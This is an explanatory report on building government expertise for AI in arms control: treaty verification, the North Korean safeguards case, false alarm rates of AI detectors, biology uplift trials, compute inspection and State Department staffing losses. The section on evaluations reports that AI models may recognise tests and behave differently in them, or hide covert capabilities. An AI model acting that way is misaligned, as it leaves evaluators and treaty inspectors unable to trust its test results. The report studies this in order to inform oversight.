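# How governments build the expertise to govern AI in arms control

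## Arms control, AI and the people who do the work

Arms control means agreements between states that limit, ban or regulate weapons or the ways armed forces use them. Diplomats negotiate the agreements, and inspectors, laboratory chemists, satellite-image analysts and lawyers work out whether the parties are keeping them. Artificial intelligence (AI) now affects both jobs, so governments need people who understand the technology as well as the treaties. Governments try to build this expertise by hiring, reorganising ministries, borrowing experts from laboratories and companies, training their existing diplomats, and working with other states.

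*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) sorts the main types of arms control agreement by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Nonproliferation agreements apply earliest and aim to stop the underlying technology from spreading. The term "nonproliferation" mostly refers to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means to make them. Bans, such as the one on landmines, leave the technology unrestricted but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. Arms-limitation treaties let states own the weapon but cap the number. Other agreements govern only its use in war. Some restraints rest on custom or unstated understandings rather than treaties.

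Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement. It is awkward because the openness that would reassure a rival can also show it where a state's forces are weak. This is one reason Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception among states. Even the agreements they count as successes, such as the bans on chemical and biological weapons, have had violators.

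### The main treaties and who checks them

Much of the work happens under four treaties, and the arrangements for checking them differ a good deal.

- The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and obliges every other member to do without nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna applies safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.
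- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons outright. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects chemical plants and has overseen the destruction of the stockpiles that members declared.
- The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate, only a small support unit in Geneva.
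- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, nevertheless runs a worldwide network of stations that record tremors, sound waves and radioactive traces.

The IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO are treaty bodies, standing international organisations that carry out a treaty or check that states comply with it. How much they can verify depends on the access states give them. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 137 had accepted both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and more places to visit. For 75 of the 137, the Agency concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For another 61, it could reach a conclusion only about the material the state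 had declared.

### One case, from declaration to decision

The gap between what a state declares and what it has was the whole problem in North Korea in 1992 and 1993. The IAEA (1993) published the briefing that its director general, Hans Blix, gave the UN Security Council on the case, and Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, added some details that Blix left out. (DPRK is the country's official abbreviation.)

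The state takes the first step by declaring its nuclear material and installations. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, and it gave the Agency its initial report on 4 May. The report listed a nearly finished "radiochemical laboratory". This was a reprocessing plant, where technicians separate plutonium, a material for bombs, from used reactor fuel. The government said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, from some damaged fuel rods, and it showed the Agency less than 100 grams of plutonium.

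IAEA inspectors visited from June and took samples. Plutonium and the waste from separating it come out of the same fuel, so their isotopes (variants of an element that differ in mass) should be consistent. But some of the waste suggested the existence of plutonium that nobody had declared, and the declared plutonium suggested that there was waste nobody had shown the inspectors. The analysts concluded that there had been several rounds of reprocessing. Blix compared the two sets of samples to gloves that don't match. He also cautioned that the analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

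The next evidence came from the United States, which gave the Agency satellite pictures. Arms controllers call a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote methods of monitoring another state "national technical means". In September 1992 two Agency officials had visited a building near the plant. Their hosts told them that it had one storey, and they saw some military equipment and nothing nuclear. Pictures from its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden, with a layout that strongly suggested nuclear waste. At another site, pictures from that autumn showed that what looked like a waste store was being covered with earth, the road to it had gone, and new trees and shrubs had appeared. Waste was worth looking for because it is hard to hide. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic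 metres of waste.

Once the Agency's staff had an assessment, the work was mostly diplomatic. Blix first asked for an informal visit with sampling because he thought North Korea would accept this more readily than a special inspection, which the Agency had never carried out at an undeclared site. When that failed, he formally requested the special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that both sites were military.

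The matter then went to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is made up of member states' representatives. In closed session, the Agency's experts explained the inconsistencies to the Board and showed it the pictures. On 25 February the Board called on North Korea to grant access, but North Korea instead announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council voted on 11 May, by 13 to none with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations.

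That was a mild response to a serious finding. In October 1994 the United States made its own deal with North Korea. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, and inspectors would wait at least five years to see the two sites. In Fischer's reading, Washington decided that it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, as long as it separated no more.

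### Where AI comes in

An analyst in 1992 had to compare those pictures by eye. An AI program can now help detect violations by going through years of satellite images of a site and flagging the ones in which a road disappears or fresh earth shows up. The analyst then decides what the change means. The IAEA is developing AI applications for safeguards. The US State Department wants an AI system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and its under secretary for arms control promised the Senate one "in the very near term" (DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*).

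The technology can also help violators. Suppose a small group wants to make a nerve agent and has found a method in the open literature, but the reaction keeps failing. A chatbot that could diagnose the failure would replace the experienced chemist the group could not recruit. Lack of skill has always been one of the barriers to making such weapons, so officials have to find out how much of the missing skill a given AI model can supply.

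States may also agree to limit AI itself. The longest-running discussion is about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) recount in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on every military use of AI is probably out of reach because the technology has so many civilian uses, but they see room for limits on particular military ones.

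### Technical and diplomatic capacity

This work requires both technical and diplomatic capacity, and one office rarely has both. Technical capacity is the staff, data, tools and procedures a state needs to judge a technical claim for itself. Diplomatic capacity is the staff and authority it needs to form a position, negotiate it and follow it through.

In a hypothetical case, one government at a meeting on chemical weapons offers the others a program that it claims can identify illicit weapons plants from satellite pictures. A small state has sent good negotiators with a clear mandate, but none of them knows to ask what pictures the developers tested the program on, or how many pesticide factories it flags by mistake. They accept the offer because it comes from an ally. Meanwhile, a university laboratory in their capital has tested a similar program and found that it often mistakes pesticide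 factories for weapons plants. The laboratory sends its result to the science ministry, which has no reason to forward it, so the delegation votes without having seen it. The state had both the technical knowledge and the negotiators who could have used it, but nobody was responsible for bringing them together.

Large states can have the same problem. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Chinese and American officials have met quietly this year to discuss US allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing. An official in such a meeting who does not know what the monitoring data can establish can only repeat the allegation or the denial. In the North Korean case, the IAEA avoided this problem by having its experts meet with the Board before the Board decided anything.

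### Why the question is pressing now

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), the last treaty capping the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. UN Secretary-General Guterres noted that this left the world without binding limits on those arsenals for the first time in more than half a century (*As New Strategic Arms-Reduction Treaty Expires, Secretary-General Warns of Grave Moment*). The treaty took effect in 2011 and allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total, according to *The Aftermath* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group.

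The treaty also let each side's inspectors choose one of the other's missiles at short notice and count its warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The host could cover the warheads to protect secrets, as long as inspectors could still count them. These visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in February 2023 Russia suspended both inspections and data exchanges, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The United States has since concluded that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, and FAS points out that this judgement relied on national technical means, without on-site inspections.

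FAS considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's bases any time soon. One of its researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton have worked out an alternative called "cooperative technical means", in which states would use their own or commercial satellites to count each other's launchers and keep track of heavy bombers. Such an agreement would depend heavily on image analysis. AI is an obvious way to process so many images, and negotiators would then need to know how often the software is wrong. Inspectors have lost access elsewhere too. The IAEA stopped all its verification work inside Iran in February because of the war there, and by early June it had carried out only one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA 2026).

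No replacement for New START is in sight. Russia offered to keep to the central limits for another year, though without verification. President Trump turned the offer down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that includes China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). DiNanno told the Senate that the administration objects to the old treaty because it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did not cover China at all. But the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) observes that China has little reason to accept limits while it holds just over 600 warheads and Russia and the United States hold more than 5,000 each. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control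 Association reports that their statement set out no steps towards limits. The NPT review conference in May also failed, deadlocked over Iran. It was the third such failure in a row, according to Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026).

New START ended because of the war in Ukraine, the growth of China's arsenal and the choices of a few leaders, and a better-staffed foreign ministry would probably not have saved it. Staffing matters more if the politics change. FAS warns that funding cuts to the State Department, the government's nuclear nonproliferation office and the leadership of US intelligence have left the US less able to carry out a follow-on agreement, even if one became possible.

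AI has advanced much faster than arms control diplomacy. Scharre and Lamberth published their study in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and wrote about AI as a component of military systems. General-purpose models now write software, interpret images and carry out long technical tasks with little supervision, and anyone with an internet connection can use them. Most of this change happened in the final five years of New START, which the United States and Russia extended in 2021.

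## What officials must be able to judge about AI

The delegation that voted for the plant-detecting program never asked for its false alarm rate, the share of harmless factories that it wrongly flagged. An official can ask for this number and work out what it implies without being able to build a detector. Officials also have to judge claims that an AI model could help someone make a weapon, and may one day have to judge whether a state is keeping to a limit on AI itself.

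### What false alarms cost

In a hypothetical example, a verification office uses an AI system to screen satellite pictures of 10,000 industrial sites, 5 of which are illicit. The system catches 95% of illicit sites and has a false alarm rate of 1%. On average, it will flag 4.75 of the illicit sites and about 100 of the 9,995 innocent ones, so fewer than 5% of its roughly 105 alerts will be real.

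Someone has to investigate every alert. If ordering new pictures, checking trade records and writing up the result takes 10 analyst-days per alert, the office faces about 1,050 analyst-days of work. An analyst works roughly 220 days a year, so the alerts from a single pass through the sites would occupy nearly five analysts full time for a year.

With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the system would raise about 55 alerts, which two and a half analysts could handle. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would not reduce their work, but it would eliminate the 23% chance that the system misses at least one of the five illicit sites.

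Accuracy is close to useless as a measure when violations are this rare. The original system is 99% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate, because nearly all the sites are compliant. An official who knows only this can keep a ministry from making a bad purchase when a salesman truthfully claims 99% accuracy.

One remedy is to require a second source before opening an investigation. If a second detector had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, both would flag only about one innocent site, and together they would still catch four or five of the illicit ones. But real detectors seldom err independently. A pesticide factory that resembles a weapons plant from above may also buy some of the same chemicals, so a program that searches trade records could flag it too.

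### Rare examples, poisoned data and hidden sites

A developer's error rates are only as reliable as the cases used to measure them, and violations are too rare to supply many. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) lists four clear clandestine nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. They were not much alike. Iraq was separating uranium with electromagnets, Iran had undeclared enrichment and heavy-water facilities, and Syria was building a reactor. A detector trained on three of these cases might not recognise the fourth.

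Four illicit sites are too few to establish a detection rate. A system that catches only 47% of illicit sites would still catch all four about one time in twenty. Developers can add simulated pictures, or lawful plants that resemble illicit ones, but then an assessor should ask how the system did on real illicit sites that the developer kept out of the training data. Innocent sites are plentiful, so the false alarm rate is easier to measure, but a rate measured on European factories may not hold for factories in South Asia.

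Somebody may also have poisoned the training data, which means tampering with it so that the system learns something false. Suppose a developer takes its labels from a public map that anyone can edit. A state could mark its weapons plant as a fertiliser works years in advance, and the system would learn that plants of that design are harmless. An assessor needs to know who supplied and labelled each picture, from a written record, and whether the inspected state could have tampered with any of the pictures or labels. If some of the data is suspect, the developer can retrain the system without it and compare the results.

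A state can also disguise the site instead of altering the data, as North Korea did with earth and shrubs in 1992. Thermal cameras combined with AI have shown some promise in finding nuclear facilities, but Allison and Herzog note that detection without a human remains difficult because states deliberately hide the signs. They add that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, which leaves little for a satellite to detect. Monitors have therefore concentrated on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium. An assessor should ask whether anyone has tested the detector against people who were trying to fool it, and which stage of a weapons programme it can detect.

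Even a correct alert may fail to persuade anyone. In 1993 the members of the IAEA's Board could look at the pictures and see the hidden lower storey. A program's score of 0.93 gives them nothing comparable to look at, and a government that distrusts the program's owner will distrust the score. So the assessor has to find out whether analysts can point to the road or the mound of earth that set off the alert, whether another state can run the program on pictures it trusts, and whether the intelligence agency that took the pictures will release them. An alert that fails all three tests can still help inspectors decide where to look, but it shouldn't be the basis of an accusation.

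### The race between detection and concealment

AI may help those hiding nuclear work more than those searching for it. Allison and Herzog give a commercial reason. AI companies improve their models at mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for it, and some of that skill carries over to nuclear engineering. Hardly anyone pays for a detector of secret centrifuge plants. Even a promising detection algorithm may go unused for years because of slow validation, bureaucracy, or concerns about sovereignty and commercial secrecy.

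Allison and Herzog turn this into a simple model that scores detection and concealment, starting at 50 for detection and 20 for concealment. Concealment rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while detection rises in steps, because governments tend to upgrade their methods after a crisis. Monitors catch nearly every secret weapons programme while detection is well ahead, but miss nine in ten once concealment is well ahead. The model assumes that some state attempts such a programme every 20 years on average. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years.

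| Time for concealment technology to double | With ordinary detector upgrades | With large, early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | below 0.01 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

If states also make more attempts when they see detection falling behind, the figures in the bottom row rise to 1.44 and 0.90.

Allison and Herzog offer the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast, and the result in the bottom row depends on its assumptions. Even the best detectors in the model reach a score of only 82, so concealment, with a ceiling of 120, is bound to overtake them if it grows fast enough. Someone who thinks that heat, waste and the size of the plants will always reveal a programme would set a lower ceiling for concealment and get a lower risk. Researchers also disagree about whether states can use the new tools. Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery's argument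 that countries often struggle to absorb complex technology into a nuclear programme. They reply that general-purpose AI is already everywhere, so most states will have people who know how to use it. Neither side has much direct evidence yet.

The model's most useful result for a ministry is that, when concealment is improving quickly, bringing a detector upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade would. Allison and Herzog list slow validation as one of the delays, and a ministry can shorten it by having staff who know how to test a detector.

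### Whether AI helps people make weapons

Officials face a different problem when a company or laboratory reports that an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon. Two findings from 2026 seem contradictory at first, and comparing them is good practice in interpreting this kind of evidence.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. For eight weeks they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process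 of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff told them what to achieve but not how to do it.

Three of the tasks formed the core of the process: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant.

Too few people finished for the trial to show that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With the numbers that did, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group was also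 ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But the models often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Together, these results suggest that mid-2025 models give beginners a modest benefit and that a very large one is unlikely.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026), the company treats the model as having reached the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns making known weapons. Anthropic judged that the model falls short of the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. OpenAI likewise treats its August release of GPT-5.6 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry.

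The trial and the system card could both be right, even if they look contradictory to a minister. The trial tested models more than a year older than Opus 5.5. Errors in analysing sequences were one of the things that held back its participants, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make far fewer of them.

The two findings also differ because Hong and colleagues measured an average effect on a particular group of people, while Anthropic decided which safeguards to apply. A company can sensibly apply safeguards before it has proof that it needs them, because omitting necessary safeguards could do far more harm than applying unnecessary ones.

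How much AI helps also depends on the user. A beginner may not notice that an answer is wrong or know what to ask next, whereas a trained scientist often will. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported such work. The trial did not measure what people like them could do with AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also doesn't show that a beginner who succeeded could make a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the steps into one project.

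The findings would conflict if a larger trial found that Opus 5.5 had no benefit for the people and tasks that Anthropic's threshold covers, but Anthropic still maintained that it did.

Officials also need to read the threshold itself, not just the verdict on whether a model meets it, because companies write their own thresholds and can revise them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected when Anthropic narrowed its higher threshold. The threshold had covered models that could significantly help people seeking novel weapons. It now covers only models that can replace scarce human experts, which Mowshowitz considers strictly harder to reach. The change matters for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic places below the higher threshold partly because the model's weaknesses limit its ability to replace such experts.

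A model may also be able to do things that its public version refuses to do. The trial measured what the model could do, since the filters were off. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, examines what public versions will answer, using 542 biology prompts that range from harmless to extremely dangerous. It found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. A briefing on a model's safeguards therefore needs a date, and an official should ask whether anyone has repeated the test since.

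### Inspecting chips, data centres and research

If states agree to limit AI itself, their inspectors will need knowledge that few arms control offices have required. An agreement might cap the computing power used to train a model or ban some kinds of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical ways of enforcing such rules by how close they are to working. The methods a treaty would need most tend to be the least developed.

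Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI to count, because fewer than two dozen factories could make them as of 2023. States could register each chip and track it from the factory to disposal. They could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is near the server. Measuring how much computing a chip has done is harder, because it would require special hardware that exists only as designs. Ansari cites an estimate that this hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. To judge any of these schemes, an inspector has to understand how owners could tamper with chips in their own buildings.

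Inspectors could visit data centres today without any new technology. Electricity use and heat can reveal a large site from a distance, but they can't show whether the machines inside are training an AI model or simulating the climate. No published study gives the false alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. Some software can recognise AI training from a computer's pattern of activity with 95% accuracy, but only if the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Officials also need to ask how many false alarms it would produce across many sites, as in the example of the 10,000 sites.

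Research is the hardest to inspect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. Nobody could find an operation that small by looking for power lines. Many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a large one, so a secret team would eventually need more machines for larger experiments, which are easier to spot. Even so, Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem and thinks that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find them. For companies that have declared their work, Scher favours automated checks of their code and of what they use their models for. An inspection team would then need both people who can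 interview a nervous employee and people who can recognise a new training method in a large body of code.

However, interviewing may become less useful. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people can advance the field, which is few enough to watch. If AI systems take over most of the research, a violator will need machines but hardly any people, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers.

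### How far the nuclear comparison goes

An experienced nuclear inspector would recognise much of this. A register of chips resembles the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and Ansari compares power monitoring with the IAEA's environmental sampling. AI and nuclear technology both depend on expensive equipment from a few suppliers. Ansari also borrows the IAEA's standard that seals don't have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking one leaves a mark that an inspector will find later. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers another precedent by allowing any member to request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, although Scher notes that no member has yet requested one.

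The differences between AI and nuclear material are at least as important as the similarities. Radiation can reveal nuclear material at a border, but a chip in a suitcase emits none. Unlike plutonium, a trained model is a file that a thief can copy any number of times while the original stays where inspectors last saw it.

Plutonium also carries evidence of its history, as the North Korean samples showed, but a finished model contains no comparable trace of the machines that trained it. Researchers are trying to create one by having developers save regular snapshots during training, so that an inspector can rerun parts of the process and check that the results match the snapshots. Ansari rates this method as still needing research, and it would not reveal undeclared machines.

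The amount of computing power that inspectors would have to watch for also keeps changing. The computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls every year, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did thirty years ago. Developers can also improve an existing model with a little further training, typically using less than 1% of the original computing power. Negotiators who write a fixed cap into a treaty would need technical staff to tell them when the cap no longer matches the level of ability it was meant to limit.

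### Why a test cannot prove that a capability is absent

States might try to avoid these problems by limiting what AI models can do instead of how developers make them. Inspectors would then rely on AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or how it behaves. One clear success in an evaluation is enough to prove that a model has an ability, but proving that it lacks the ability is harder.

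Part of the difficulty is statistical. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 3% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of failing 100 test attempts in a row. Someone with patience and a way to recognise a correct answer could keep trying until the model succeeded.

The testers may also have failed to find everything the model can do. With better instructions, extra software tools or a little further training, a model can succeed at a task it always failed in the standard test, and nobody can be sure of having tried everything. Scher concludes that it isn't currently feasible to establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently in them. Scher finds that evaluators have no method that stays reliable when this happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that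 the company's models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that they are aware of being tested more often than it believes.

Outside evaluators work under practical limits too. METR (2026), an independent group that tests AI models, had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for capability tests before its release. It assessed whether the model could speed up AI research, and stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The evaluation is still useful, but a diplomat who cited it as proof that the model was safe would be claiming far more than METR did. Testing also requires inspectors to know that a model exists.

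In a treaty, a test result can therefore expose a violation or justify a closer look, as Scher suggests, but can't certify compliance on its own. Inspectors would have to combine it with records, site visits and interviews.

### The skills each task requires

Hardly anyone will have all the skills in the table below. Diplomats need to know enough to ask the questions in the middle column and be able to reach people who can answer them before the vote.

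| Task | What officials must find out | Skills the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an AI detector | How many alerts it will raise, how many will be real, and how many analysts the work will take | Basic probability, test design, staff planning |
| Check the evidence behind a detector | Who supplied the data, how few real violations it contains, and how a state could poison it or hide from the system | Machine learning, image analysis, knowledge of how states make the weapon |
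| Present a finding to other governments | Whether they can see the evidence and repeat the analysis | Treaty law, rules on releasing intelligence, clear explanation |
| Judge whether a model helps weapon makers | Which model and users the study covered, whether safeguards were on, and how large an effect it could have missed | Laboratory biology or chemistry, trial statistics |
| Inspect chips and data centres | Where the chips are, what they are doing, and how an owner could disguise it | Hardware security, data-centre operations, inventory accounting |
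| Monitor AI research | Whether a project breaks the rules and whether a secret one exists | AI research experience, code review, interviewing, intelligence analysis |
| Interpret an AI evaluation | How hard the testers tried, what access they had, and whether the model may have recognised the test | AI evaluation, statistics, knowledge of the company's thresholds |

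## Why qualified staff are scarce, and how governments try to hire and keep them

A shortage of qualified staff can be any of four problems. A country may have too few people who know both AI and arms control. It may have such people but no posts for them in the offices that handle treaties. The posts may exist, but the pay or promotion prospects may be too poor to attract suitable people. Or the government may have had the experts and lost them through resignation, retirement or dismissal.

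A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another. Suppose a foreign ministry doubles the salary of its one AI adviser on chemical weapons. The raise will help if good candidates kept turning the job down. But if the ministry needs four advisers and has only had the budget for one, it still lacks three and has less money to hire them.

| Shortage | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that can mislead |
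|---|---|---|
| Too few people with both kinds of knowledge | Well-paid posts attract few qualified applicants, and companies and research institutes struggle to fill similar ones | A small number of applicants, which may only reflect poor pay |
| Too few posts | Offices turn qualified applicants away, or one official covers the work of several | A low vacancy rate, since a post that nobody created cannot be vacant |
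| Poor pay or promotion | Candidates refuse offers, or staff leave at the grade where promotion stops, and give that as the reason | The salaries of top AI researchers, if the office needs a different kind of specialist |
| Loss of existing experts | Personnel records show specialists leaving and their work stopping | Surveys of how many people think they might leave |

### The Advisory Board's diagnosis

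In October 2022 the US State Department asked its International Security Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, to study how AI would affect arms control, nonproliferation and verification. Shirley Ann Jackson, a physicist who once chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, led the study group. The Board completed its 68-page report in October 2023, and the Department released it on 16 November, according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023).

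The Board found that most people with AI skills worked for companies and that many of them were young. Government pay was far below what companies offered, and the Department's personnel system was underfunded. The Board's chair, Edwin Dorn, wrote that the Department and its partners in government would need to make "fundamental changes". Nextgov also highlighted a finding that the US government had no consensus on how to approach the risks of combining AI with biotechnology. This makes hiring harder too, because an office will struggle to write a job description if it hasn't decided what work it wants done.

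To attract and keep specialists, the Board proposed putting science into the entrance examinations, creating fellowships with fast hiring, and offering internships of six to nine months. It also proposed retention bonuses and extra pay for technical skills, modelled on what diplomats get for languages. (Its proposals for liaison posts and a diplomatic reserve were ways to borrow experts rather than employ them.)

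Most of this diagnosis concerns pay and recruitment. If the talent is in companies, the people exist, but the Department has failed to attract them. Their youth makes this harder, because the government has had trouble recruiting people under 30 for any kind of job. Fewer than one in ten federal employees are under 30, compared with about one in five workers overall.

### Which shortages the evidence supports

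The shortage of people who know both AI and arms control is the hardest of the four problems to measure, because labour statistics have no category for them. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people can advance AI research. If one in a thousand of them also knew a weapons treaty well, there would be at most a few dozen such people in the world. But a ministry rarely needs one person with both kinds of knowledge. To test a system that detects weapons plants, for example, it needs someone competent in machine learning who can work with a chemist, and many more people could fill one of those two roles.

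About half of the posts in the British civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns in 2024 went unfilled, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025). Britain may have had too few specialists, or the civil service may have paid too little to attract them, and it is hard to tell which from the vacancy figure. The figure also covers the whole civil service, so it doesn't show whether posts dealing with weapons treaties were harder or easier to fill than others.

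Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, has tried to attract specialists by raising pay. In 2025 it advertised packages of up to £145,000 for its most senior researchers, made up of a civil service salary of £68,770 and a technical allowance of £76,230. The institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so at least some qualified specialists were willing to work for a government. Pay may not have been the main attraction, since the institute also offers early access to unreleased models, which a foreign ministry would find harder to match than the allowance.

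The highest salary on the main US federal pay scale in 2025 was $195,200, while Anthropic was advertising $315,000 to $560,000 for researchers who study the inner workings of AI models. Arms control offices need people who can check test data, question a company's evaluation and explain the answer to an ambassador, and hardly any need to outbid Anthropic for its researchers. A fairer comparison would use the pay of image analysts, statisticians and security engineers, whose company salaries are usually much closer to the federal maximum.

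Besides pay, the hiring process can also put candidates off. The State Department's *Foreign Service Officer Handout October 2023* (2023) describes the steps for becoming a diplomat at the time the Board reported. Candidates wrote personal narratives and took a test, and a panel reviewed their files. Those who passed went on to a further assessment, then medical and security clearance, then a suitability review. Candidates who passed every step joined a hiring register and waited for the Department to invite them to a training class.

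Hiring and security clearance each take months. Federal agencies took an average of 101 days to hire someone in 2023, against a government target of 80. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates most applicants for federal clearances, needed about eight months for a typical top-secret case in early 2025. The State Department runs its own investigations, so its times may differ. Even so, a machine learning graduate with a company offer that expires in two weeks is unlikely to wait.

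The State Department employs Foreign Service officers, who move between posts at home and abroad, and civil servants, who mostly stay in Washington. In *Getting State Back into Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, written as the Biden administration prepared to take office, retired ambassador Laura Kennedy found that the number of Foreign Service posts in the arms control bureaus had dwindled over the years. In the bureau responsible for verification, the career ladder for these officers was "virtually nonexistent". Diplomats filled the arms control posts in Vienna and Geneva but usually not the matching ones in Washington, so they often arrived abroad without having worked on the subject and had nowhere to use their experience afterwards.

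In 2011 the Department brought John Ordway out of retirement to head the US side of the commission that dealt with New START's implementation. Kennedy credits him with diplomatic skill and deep knowledge of Russia and its language. The appointment suggests that few serving officers had both. Foreign Service officers can retire at 50 after 20 years of service and must normally retire at 65, so the Department can lose negotiators long before they stop being useful.

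Kennedy wanted to restore the Foreign Service's role, which matters when weighing the evidence. Fewer posts for diplomats don't necessarily mean fewer experts, because civil servants, whom Kennedy praises, do much of the technical work. But the bureaus lose people who have both worked on the technical issues and lived in the countries concerned. Kennedy suggested that the Department's personnel chief review the staffing charts and add mid-level and senior posts for diplomats.

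### Experts who leave

Since the Board reported, departures have become the best-documented of the four problems in the United States. The Senior Foreign Service, the diplomatic equivalent of generals, shrank by about 40%, from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*. The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union, estimated in *At the Breaking Point* (2025) that a quarter of the whole Foreign Service had left in under a year. Its *State Department Reform Plan Raises More Questions Than Answers* (2026) put the loss since January 2025 at "more than 20 percent", so the total is approximate.

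Some left by choice and others were dismissed, including some of the 1,300 State Department employees whom Secretary Rubio laid off in July 2025 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). Rubio has described the cuts as streamlining a bloated bureaucracy. Cuts could in principle improve the department if they removed duplicated work and kept the specialists. The total doesn't show whether this happened in arms control, because it doesn't separate chemical weapons experts from consular officers. A more useful count would list the specialists in each treaty office before and after the cuts, and the tasks that nobody now does.

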